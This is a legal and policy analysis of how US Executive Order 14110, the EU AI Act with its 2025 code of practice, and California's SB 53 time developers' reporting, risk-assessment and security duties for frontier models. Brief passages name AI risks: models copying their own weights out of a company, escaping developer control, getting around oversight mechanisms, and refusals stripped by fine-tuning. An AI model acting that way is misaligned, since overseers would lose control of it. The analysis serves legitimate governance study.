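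The cloud company, rather than the developer, would have reported the training run in this part of the scheme. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate an upper limit on the training compute, though it may not know what the customer is training. The interim test required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster above the threshold in a single data centre, so a customer could have avoided it by splitting a run across two sites.

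These sections also had a different legal basis. Biden's letter to Congress, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), places them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. He relied on an emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. This avoided the main objections to the domestic reports, since there was a declared emergency and the rules concerned foreign customers. Commerce proposed a rule based on these sections in January 2024.

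### The revocation

Public comments on the domestic reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in a version of its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) based on a mid-November copy. Commerce never finalized the rule.

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other orders and memoranda through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He gave no specific reason for revoking Executive Order 14110. He also told two of his advisers to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. In a March letter to Congress, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed the revocation and added that the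 emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect.

The instruction to require reports lapsed, and so did the interim thresholds, which had no other legal source. The instruction to make cloud companies report foreign training runs also lapsed. The order that the proposed domestic rule was meant to implement was no longer in effect.

The revocation removed the president's instruction to survey AI developers, and American developers no longer had a standing duty under section 4.2 to tell the federal government about a training run before it began. Commerce could still send them another mandatory survey, because its authority to run surveys under the Defense Production Act came from an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, which is not on Trump's list of revoked orders.

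## Compute notification and market placement under the EU AI Act, from 2024

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in effect in the United States. Both required developers to report their largest training runs to a government, but the AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of the resulting models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it may learn this before training starts. Most of the developer's other duties begin with *placing on the market*, which means first making the model available on the Union market.

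Articles 51 to 55 contain the main rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for identifying these models. A model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took, because it can't do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

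Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

### Notification within two weeks

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires notification within two weeks after a model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline can therefore fall before the model exists.

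Recital 112 justifies this on the grounds that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because large training runs take a lot of planning and developers allocate the chips in advance. (Recitals are the explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts to interpret its articles.) The European Commission's guidelines are stricter, and say that a developer whose estimate at the planning stage is already above 10^25 should notify on the basis of that estimate.

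Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples plans to offer its model to European customers. On 1 February it estimates that a training run starting on 1 March will use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training begins. If the deadline depended only on when the run actually crossed the compute threshold, which would happen on 3 March, the start-up would have until 17 March.

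A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute. For example, it might plan a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then decide in May to add reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^24. The new total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the two weeks for notification run from the decision in May because that is when the developer knows it will cross the threshold. The guidelines extend this monitoring to the model's whole life cycle, including after release.

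The notification can be short. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. Developers submit it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The American order required developers to report much more, including test results and how they secured the model's weights. Like the order, Article 52 doesn't make developers wait for an answer before training a model.

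The duty to notify probably doesn't cover a model that its developer never intends to place on the Union market. Under the guidelines, companies are expected to notify if they train or plan to train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". On this reading, a company that trains a very large model only for its own research wouldn't have to notify unless its plans changed.

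### Arguing against the classification

Passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. With its notification, a developer can argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof and can use benchmark results or, if it hasn't trained the model yet, forecasts of them.

A developer can't get a model out of the upper tier by relying on safeguards. A model that could help someone build a weapon stays there even if it refuses every such request, because the European Commission considers that the risk remains and the developer has to keep managing it. The American order treated safeguards the same way.

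The standard set by "the most advanced models" rises over time, so a developer's case improves as its competitors' models get better. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than one at 10^26.

Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

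The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power matters for models that reach frontier capability with less compute. For example, a developer might train a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a much larger parent model, whose training doesn't count towards the total. Under the guidelines, the developer has no duty to notify, but the Commission can designate the model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

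If a developer's model passes the threshold and the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the developer. The duties then apply from when the model crossed the threshold rather than from its designation. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

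### Placing on the market

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time, for use or distribution, as part of a commercial activity. This includes supplying it free of charge, as with a free chatbot. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through a programming interface or cloud service, uploading it for download, copying it onto a customer's servers, and building it into a mobile app.

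The Act defines a "provider" of a general-purpose model as someone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The duties fall on providers, wherever they are based.

| Article | What the provider must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that the model will pass it |
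| 53 | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | From placement, with updates to the documentation throughout the life cycle |
| 54 | Appoint a representative in the Union, if based outside it | Before placement |
| 55 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware | Continuously, from a starting point that the Act leaves unclear |

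Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation duties in Article 53 and the duty to appoint a representative in Article 54, unless the model has systemic risk. They need a copyright policy and a summary of training content in either case.

The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 states this exclusion more narrowly, limiting it to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. A model that its developer is still testing would normally be excluded, but a court that followed the recital would not exclude it if the company also used it to handle customer complaints.

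### A developer's use of its own model

A model counts as placed on the market when its developer releases it and, under recital 97, also when the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system on the market or "into service". The recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights.

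The guidelines also state the converse of this exemption. Their examples of placement on the market include a model used for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

Suppose the start-up is in Berlin and uses the model in-house over the summer before releasing it in November. If it uses the model to screen job applicants, that affects people's rights, so the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market months before its release. If staff use the model only to summarise meetings, the exemption should apply. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its successor is much harder to classify, because the guidelines don't explain what "essential" means. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, or that the successor isn't a product yet. The Commission could reply that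 a company which develops all its products this way plainly depends on the model.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, argues that the Act could cover a good deal of internal use. His main argument has these steps:

1. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union".
2. A model needs tools, permissions and other software around it to do useful work, so a developer that uses a general-purpose model in-house has usually built it into a system.
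3. Using that system in the Union puts it into service.
4. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the system as placed on the market.

He also considers a shorter argument, that any use in a company's own business is a "commercial activity" and therefore counts as placement on the market. He finds it less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

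Recital 97's exemption for internal processes, which applies "in any case", is a problem for the main argument. If nearly every internal system counted as placement, the exemption would cover almost nothing. A court that wanted to give effect to the whole recital would probably accept Pistillo's argument only for internal uses outside the exemption. It would then have to decide which uses are essential.

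Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim that this covers using AI to automate AI research. Pistillo doubts it, because recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. To locate the boundary, he turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction and defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves would be scientific, while using a model to improve the company's next product would not. The AI Act sets no comparable quantity limit, so the analogy doesn't show how large an experiment can become before it stops being scientific.

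The period at issue can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before it released the model.

### New versions and the one-third rule

Everything a developer does to its model after the main pre-training run begins, before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle. A developer that fine-tunes its model every month doesn't create a new model each time, but it has to keep the documentation current and continue to assess the risks.

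A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third of the compute that went into the original model.

For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the calculation is:

(1.2 × 10^26) ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP

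A company that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain this model becomes the provider of the modified version. It must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, but its Article 53 documentation only has to cover the modification. A modifier using the cluster from the earlier examples would reach the 4 × 10^25 FLOP limit in about 11.6 days.

A company that spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP modifying the same model stays below the limit and does not become a provider under this criterion, even though training a new model from scratch with that much compute would reach three times the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission says it uses a relative limit because any given modification takes more compute on a larger model.

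Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, this is one twelfth of the limit for a modifier that knows the true figure, and the cluster would reach it in about 23 hours.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark. Compute is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes, since removing a model's refusals can greatly increase its risk with only a small amount of fine-tuning. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a modification as significant, but a company that relied on the compute figure would have no warning.

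### Whether Article 55 applies before placement

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the development, the placing on the market or the use of their models. It is unclear whether a developer can breach this article before placing a model on the market. For example, thieves might copy the start-up's nearly finished model in April because it is kept on badly protected servers. The start-up would have broken its duty to secure the model under an early reading, but under a late reading it would have had no such duty until it placed the model on the market.

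Supporters of the early reading can point to the word "development" in Article 55. Under Recital 114, providers should take measures throughout the model's life cycle, which the Commission considers to begin with pre-training. Recital 115 applies the same idea to cybersecurity. Under the guidelines, a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the condition for systemic risk, and a model can pass 10^25 FLOP in the first week of training. Pistillo also cites Article 55 as an example of a duty that can apply before public release, if the Act covers the model at all.

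The definitions favour the reading that the duties begin when a model is placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and a model in development is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act. Under Recital 97, the obligations should apply "once" the models are on the market. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The word "development" in Article 55 may describe where a risk comes from rather than when the duty begins. For example, a hidden flaw caused by bad training data is a risk from development, but a provider could assess it just before release.

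Article 2(8) is the best argument that the duties start only at market placement, because it is an operative provision and a recital can't override one. But taken literally, it would also cancel the advance notification in Article 52, which is operative too. The definition of "provider" causes the same problem, since Article 52 requires a "provider" to notify before it has placed anything on the market. Those who think the duties start earlier can argue that if "provider" includes a developer who intends to release a model in Article 52, it should mean the same in Article 55.

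A court could avoid the contradiction by treating notification as a specific exception and postponing every other duty until placement. That would give effect to both articles, and it seems the easier reading to defend on the text alone. But the security duty would then start only after a period in which thieves could already have taken the unreleased model. Developers would still have to do some work before placement, because they can't complete a serious evaluation on launch day.

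Even the early reading offers little basis for regulating a model that its developer never intends to release or put into service in the Union, because the developer is not preparing to become a provider of that model.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, encourages developers to cooperate informally during training. The voluntary code of practice also contains measures that apply before release.

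### Dates, fines and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected notice by 16 August from companies that were already training or planning a model with systemic risk for the Union market.

For the first year, the Commission could designate models and rule on developers' arguments against classification, but it had no power to investigate, order corrections or impose fines. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) describes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Amendments to the Act had by then postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement against providers of general-purpose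 models began on schedule.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission doesn't require them to retrain these models if retraining is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify such cases. The extra time seems to cover updates too, because later versions belong to the same model. A company that released a model in July 2025 and has fine-tuned it since may therefore have until August 2027, while a competitor that released a new model in September 2025 had to comply at once.

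The Commission can request information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model recalled from the market. Under Article 91, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of a request for information, and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

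Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is 600 million euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of 50 million, it is 15 million, or 30% of turnover. The civil penalty in California's SB 53 would not apply to a start-up of that size.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq calls such requests a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

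## When the EU code of practice of 2025 requires risk assessment

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves it unclear when a developer must start assessing systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. A developer that follows it adopts a risk framework and tests its model during training. The developer then completes a full assessment before release and normally reports the results to the AI Office by the release date.

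The code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a tool for showing compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted its three chapters. The rules on risk assessment are in the Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models.

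### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2025), Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the Commission's list of signatories.

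The safety chapter probably affects only some of the signatories. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed that about five to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the Act. The European Commission requires it to report its measures to the AI Office and expects it to explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For companies that adhere to the code, the Commission concentrates on checking that they follow it.

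The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* (2025), calls the benefit of signing a "presumption of compliance". The Commission promises less than that. It lets companies rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory that ignored its commitments could not use the code for this purpose. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

### The safety framework

A signatory first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The signatory must confirm the framework (approve it internally) within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

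Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples has signed the code. It notifies the Commission on 15 February, so it must confirm its framework by 15 March. It starts training on 1 March, and by the 15 March deadline the run will have used about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of the planned total.

The two-week limit matters when notification comes late. For example, a developer might cross the threshold only during post-training, notify the Commission on 1 June and plan to release the model on 20 June. It would then have to confirm the framework by 6 June, two weeks before release, rather than by 29 June, four weeks after notification.

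One framework can cover all of a company's models, so an established developer doesn't have to write a new one for each training run. Every 12 months after placing a model on the market, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework. It must check sooner if it has reason to doubt either, for instance after a near miss.

### Risk tiers and forecasts

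Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each of these, the framework must define *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework also outlines the safeguards that each tier requires.

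The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

Suppose a developer's current model can exploit known software vulnerabilities, and the next cyber tier is for models that can find and exploit unknown ones without help. The framework requires stronger protection of the model's weights at that tier. In March, the developer estimates a 70% chance that its next model will reach the tier by July. It then has four months to improve its security, whereas a developer that waited for the final tests might have to start that work with the finished model already on its servers.

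A signatory also has to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, even if the risk is acceptable today. If an April test shows that the model is close to the next tier, the developer could therefore have to add new safeguards before it continues training.

The company defines the tiers and makes the forecasts itself. It could set the next tier so high that it never has to strengthen its safeguards, though it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

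### Evaluations during development

The chapter requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in the framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a change in who has access to the model, or a new capability such as tool use. The evaluations can be automated tests and don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation.

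The start-up could choose to test its model at 10^25 FLOP and each time the total doubles. On its cluster, these tests would take place after about 3, 6, 12 and 23 days. It could add one test before its staff get access in the summer and another before the model can run code on company servers. The compute-based tests would detect gradual improvement during pre-training, and the other two would detect risks that depend on how the company uses the model.

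The code sets no minimum number of tests. If a result is worrying, the developer has to broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full process early.

Signatories also agree to protect the model throughout its life cycle, though they can increase security in stages as it becomes more capable. They have to consider attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to one million euros and their own attack infrastructure. They also have to consider threats from insiders, including AI models, which might for example copy their own weights out of the company. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

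### The decision to release and the model report

A signatory must complete the full assessment before placing a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and later changes can make a model more capable.

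The developer may go ahead with the model's development, release or use (including the company's own use) only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is a stronger commitment than anything in Executive Order 14110. But the developer decides what is acceptable, and the chapter doesn't require it to wait for the AI Office's approval.

The developer then sends the AI Office a *model report*. It includes:

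- the reasons why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would fail
- evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part
- how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

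The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that significantly change the risks. If the start-up releases its model on Monday 2 November, the AI Office may have to wait until 23 November for the full test results.

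Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in the report. The code also requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Updates after release

A signatory must update the report within a "reasonable" time when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reason could be further training, new tools, a different use, a serious incident, or better tests that show the original ones missed something. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version.

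For its most capable models on the market, a company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it in less than a month, or if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process. The company must give the AI Office access to any update within five business days of approving it.

| Step | When a signatory must complete it |
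|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before placement |
| Give it to the AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Lighter evaluations | At points the developer chooses, throughout the life cycle |
| Full assessment | Before placement, and again for report updates |
| Model report | By placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
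| Regular report update | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months after placement, or sooner if there are grounds |

The code also gives outsiders a larger role after release. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

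### What signatories have published

Several companies had similar documents before the code appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists an OpenAI framework from April 2025 and an Anthropic one from May. Google DeepMind and xAI issued theirs in the two months after they signed. Meta has one too, although it refused to sign. Anthropic described the code's frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

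METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a template based on the code (METR, 2025). The template has places to list the risk tiers, the dates when a company might reach higher tiers, and the specific points during development when evaluations take place.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with both the code and California's SB 53. The framework's definition of loss of control shows the influence of both. It includes a model that escapes its developer's control and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which closely follows the Californian law.

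OpenAI's framework is looser than the code on timing. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life cycle, including during development, while the code requires signatories to assess risks continuously. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's July post about its compliance, emphasises testing before release and does not mention tests at set points in training.

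### Whether the code moves assessment earlier than the Act

A developer that signs the code agrees to test its model and protect the weights during development, so it can't argue that its duties begin only when it places the model on the market. In the earlier example of the theft in April, the start-up would have broken its commitments under the code, whichever reading of Article 55 is correct.

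It is less certain whether the Commission could fine a signatory for skipping its tests during training. The fines are for breaches of the Act, which the code doesn't change. If the Court of Justice decided that Article 55 applies only once a model is placed on the market, the signatory would have broken a voluntary commitment but probably not the law.

The AI Office learns much less during training than the developer does. It would hear about the start-up's planned model in February and see the framework in March, but it wouldn't receive the full results until November. Over the summer, while the start-up's staff used the model, the company would have to consider the risks acceptable but wouldn't have to send the AI Office its reasons. The AI Office can request the records that signatories must keep of their assessments, but this helps only if its staff know there is something to ask about.

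The start-up would never have to submit a model report if it kept the model in-house and this use did not count as placing it on the market.

### Objections to the code

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is partly justified. The chapter often requires "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" measures, and it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. A company that signs can't know how much work those measures will involve in two years. It may also be committing to do work during development that the Act doesn't require. But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, since the company must still comply with Article 55, which is vaguer than the code, and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

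The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Companies can decline, as Meta did, but they face pressure to sign because signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Supporters argue that this pressure is useful. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, welcomed the code as a powerful incentive for developers to adopt measurably safer practices. Researchers who want stricter oversight worry more about whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it. In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they wanted the EU to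 be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The random samples and outside evaluators partly address this concern, and the Commission has been able to test models itself since August 2026. But none of these measures lets the AI Office routinely check the tests a company runs during training.

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs had warned that the AI Office needed more staff, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also expected the 10^25 threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years, far more than the chapter was designed for. The Commission can raise the threshold or remove individual models from the upper tier, but either takes time.

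Their request for a dedicated whistleblower channel has made more progress. By August 2026 the Commission had launched a tool for reporting alleged breaches of the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). An employee who saw their company skip a planned evaluation could use the tool to alert the AI Office months before the model report was due.

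## California's SB 53 and its duties at deployment and during internal use

The EU code commits its signatories to testing a model while they train it, but no company has to sign. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before they started training a model, to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk.

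### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, publish a safety protocol (with redactions if necessary), and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

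The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could neither use nor release the model.

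The start-up from the earlier examples would have needed its protocol and shutdown capability by 1 March, and its risk assessment before staff started using the model in the summer. Its small revenue would not have exempted it. Its training run takes about 83 million chip-hours, so the run would have passed the cost threshold at any price above $1.20 per chip-hour.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and compute to select models. He argued that this could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe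 before acting.

The message contains no objection to duties before training as such. SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold, even though Newsom had criticised thresholds of this kind. He may have found it easier to accept in a disclosure law, since a badly chosen threshold does less damage if it only triggers paperwork than if it can stop a company from using its model.

### The expert report and the turn to disclosure

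Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare a report on how California should govern frontier AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their safety practices and report harmful incidents, outsiders evaluate their models, and the law protects whistleblowers. It argues that outsiders know too little about how companies test and secure their models, and that disclosure would help legislators write better rules later.

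The report also influenced how SB 53 treats internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, quotes the report's warning that capable systems may learn to get around oversight mechanisms. The committee added that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, when no transparency report exists yet.

Legislators removed much of the bill's verification before passing it. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual independent audits from 2030, but the final version requires none. The draft the committee was considering also required developers to publish their assessments of the risks of internal use. Under the final version, developers send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence. According to the September analysis, legislators also cut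 the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### When training begins

The start-up becomes a frontier developer when it starts training on 1 March, because it intends to exceed 10^26 operations. But AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than that many operations. On a literal reading, the start-up has no frontier model until about 30 March, when the run passes the threshold. The interim wording of Executive Order 14110 had a similar problem.

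The whistleblower rules avoid this problem because they refer to "foundation models", a term defined without a compute threshold. From the first day of training, the start-up may not punish or silence employees who handle critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. During training, these employees may be the state's only source of information about the model.

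The ban on materially false statements concerns the risks of a developer's "frontier models", so it is less clear whether it covers an unfinished model. It seems to, though a company could argue otherwise. The Act describes a frontier developer as someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that a model can count as one before its training ends. The Act also instructs courts to interpret it liberally. In any case, the company's argument would no longer work once the training run passes 10^26 operations.

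The start-up doesn't have to tell California that it has started training or become a frontier developer. Article 52 of the EU AI Act would require it to notify the Commission of the same run if it planned to release the model in Europe.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer (one that also passes the Act's revenue test) must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The Act sets no separate deadline for the framework, so a company with enough revenue appears to need one as soon as it starts its first training run above the compute threshold.

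The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Several of them concern models that it hasn't released:

- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff
- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

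The Act doesn't define "extensively". Giving a model to every programmer in the company probably counts and a pilot with five engineers probably doesn't, but a company has a lot of room to decide what qualifies.

The Act also sets no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards. It requires the company to describe its approach and then follow that description. If a company commits in its framework to running a cyber evaluation before more than 100 employees get access to a model, skipping that evaluation breaks the law, even if the model never leaves the company. The framework can therefore create duties at stages where the Act itself requires nothing specific.

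The company can also change its promises. It must review the framework every year, and it has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. It could drop the promised evaluation on 1 June, give all its staff access on 2 June, and publish the change by 1 July. The Act doesn't define what counts as a good justification. Precise promises expose companies to penalties, so the compliance duty gives them some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

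### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

The schedule doesn't depend on when a company starts using a particular model. Suppose a large developer sends its summary on 1 June, gives its staff a new model the next day, and releases that model on 20 August. Its next summary is due on 1 September. By then, the public will have had the transparency report for 12 days. The office may have learned nothing about the internal use before the model was released.

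The duty also covers only assessments the company has made. The framework has to explain how the company assesses these risks, so a company that never assessed them would have trouble showing that it followed a credible framework. But the Act doesn't prescribe how often a company must assess them or what an assessment must include.

The office must keep the summaries secure and limit access to staff who need to know their contents. The public can't obtain them through a records request. The Act requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit, but not these summaries. It also doesn't give the office power to stop a company from using a model if a summary is alarming.

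### What counts as deployment

The transparency report is due by the time a developer makes a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", even without a public launch. A developer that gives 20 banks access so that they can look for flaws in their own software has deployed the model, because the banks are using it for their own purposes.

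The exception for outside testers covers access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This is sensible because the developer needs the results of such tests for its report. Early-access programmes are harder to classify. If customers use an unfinished model in their daily work and send comments, the developer could call this evaluation, although the customers benefit as they would from a released product. The Act contains no test for identifying the primary purpose.

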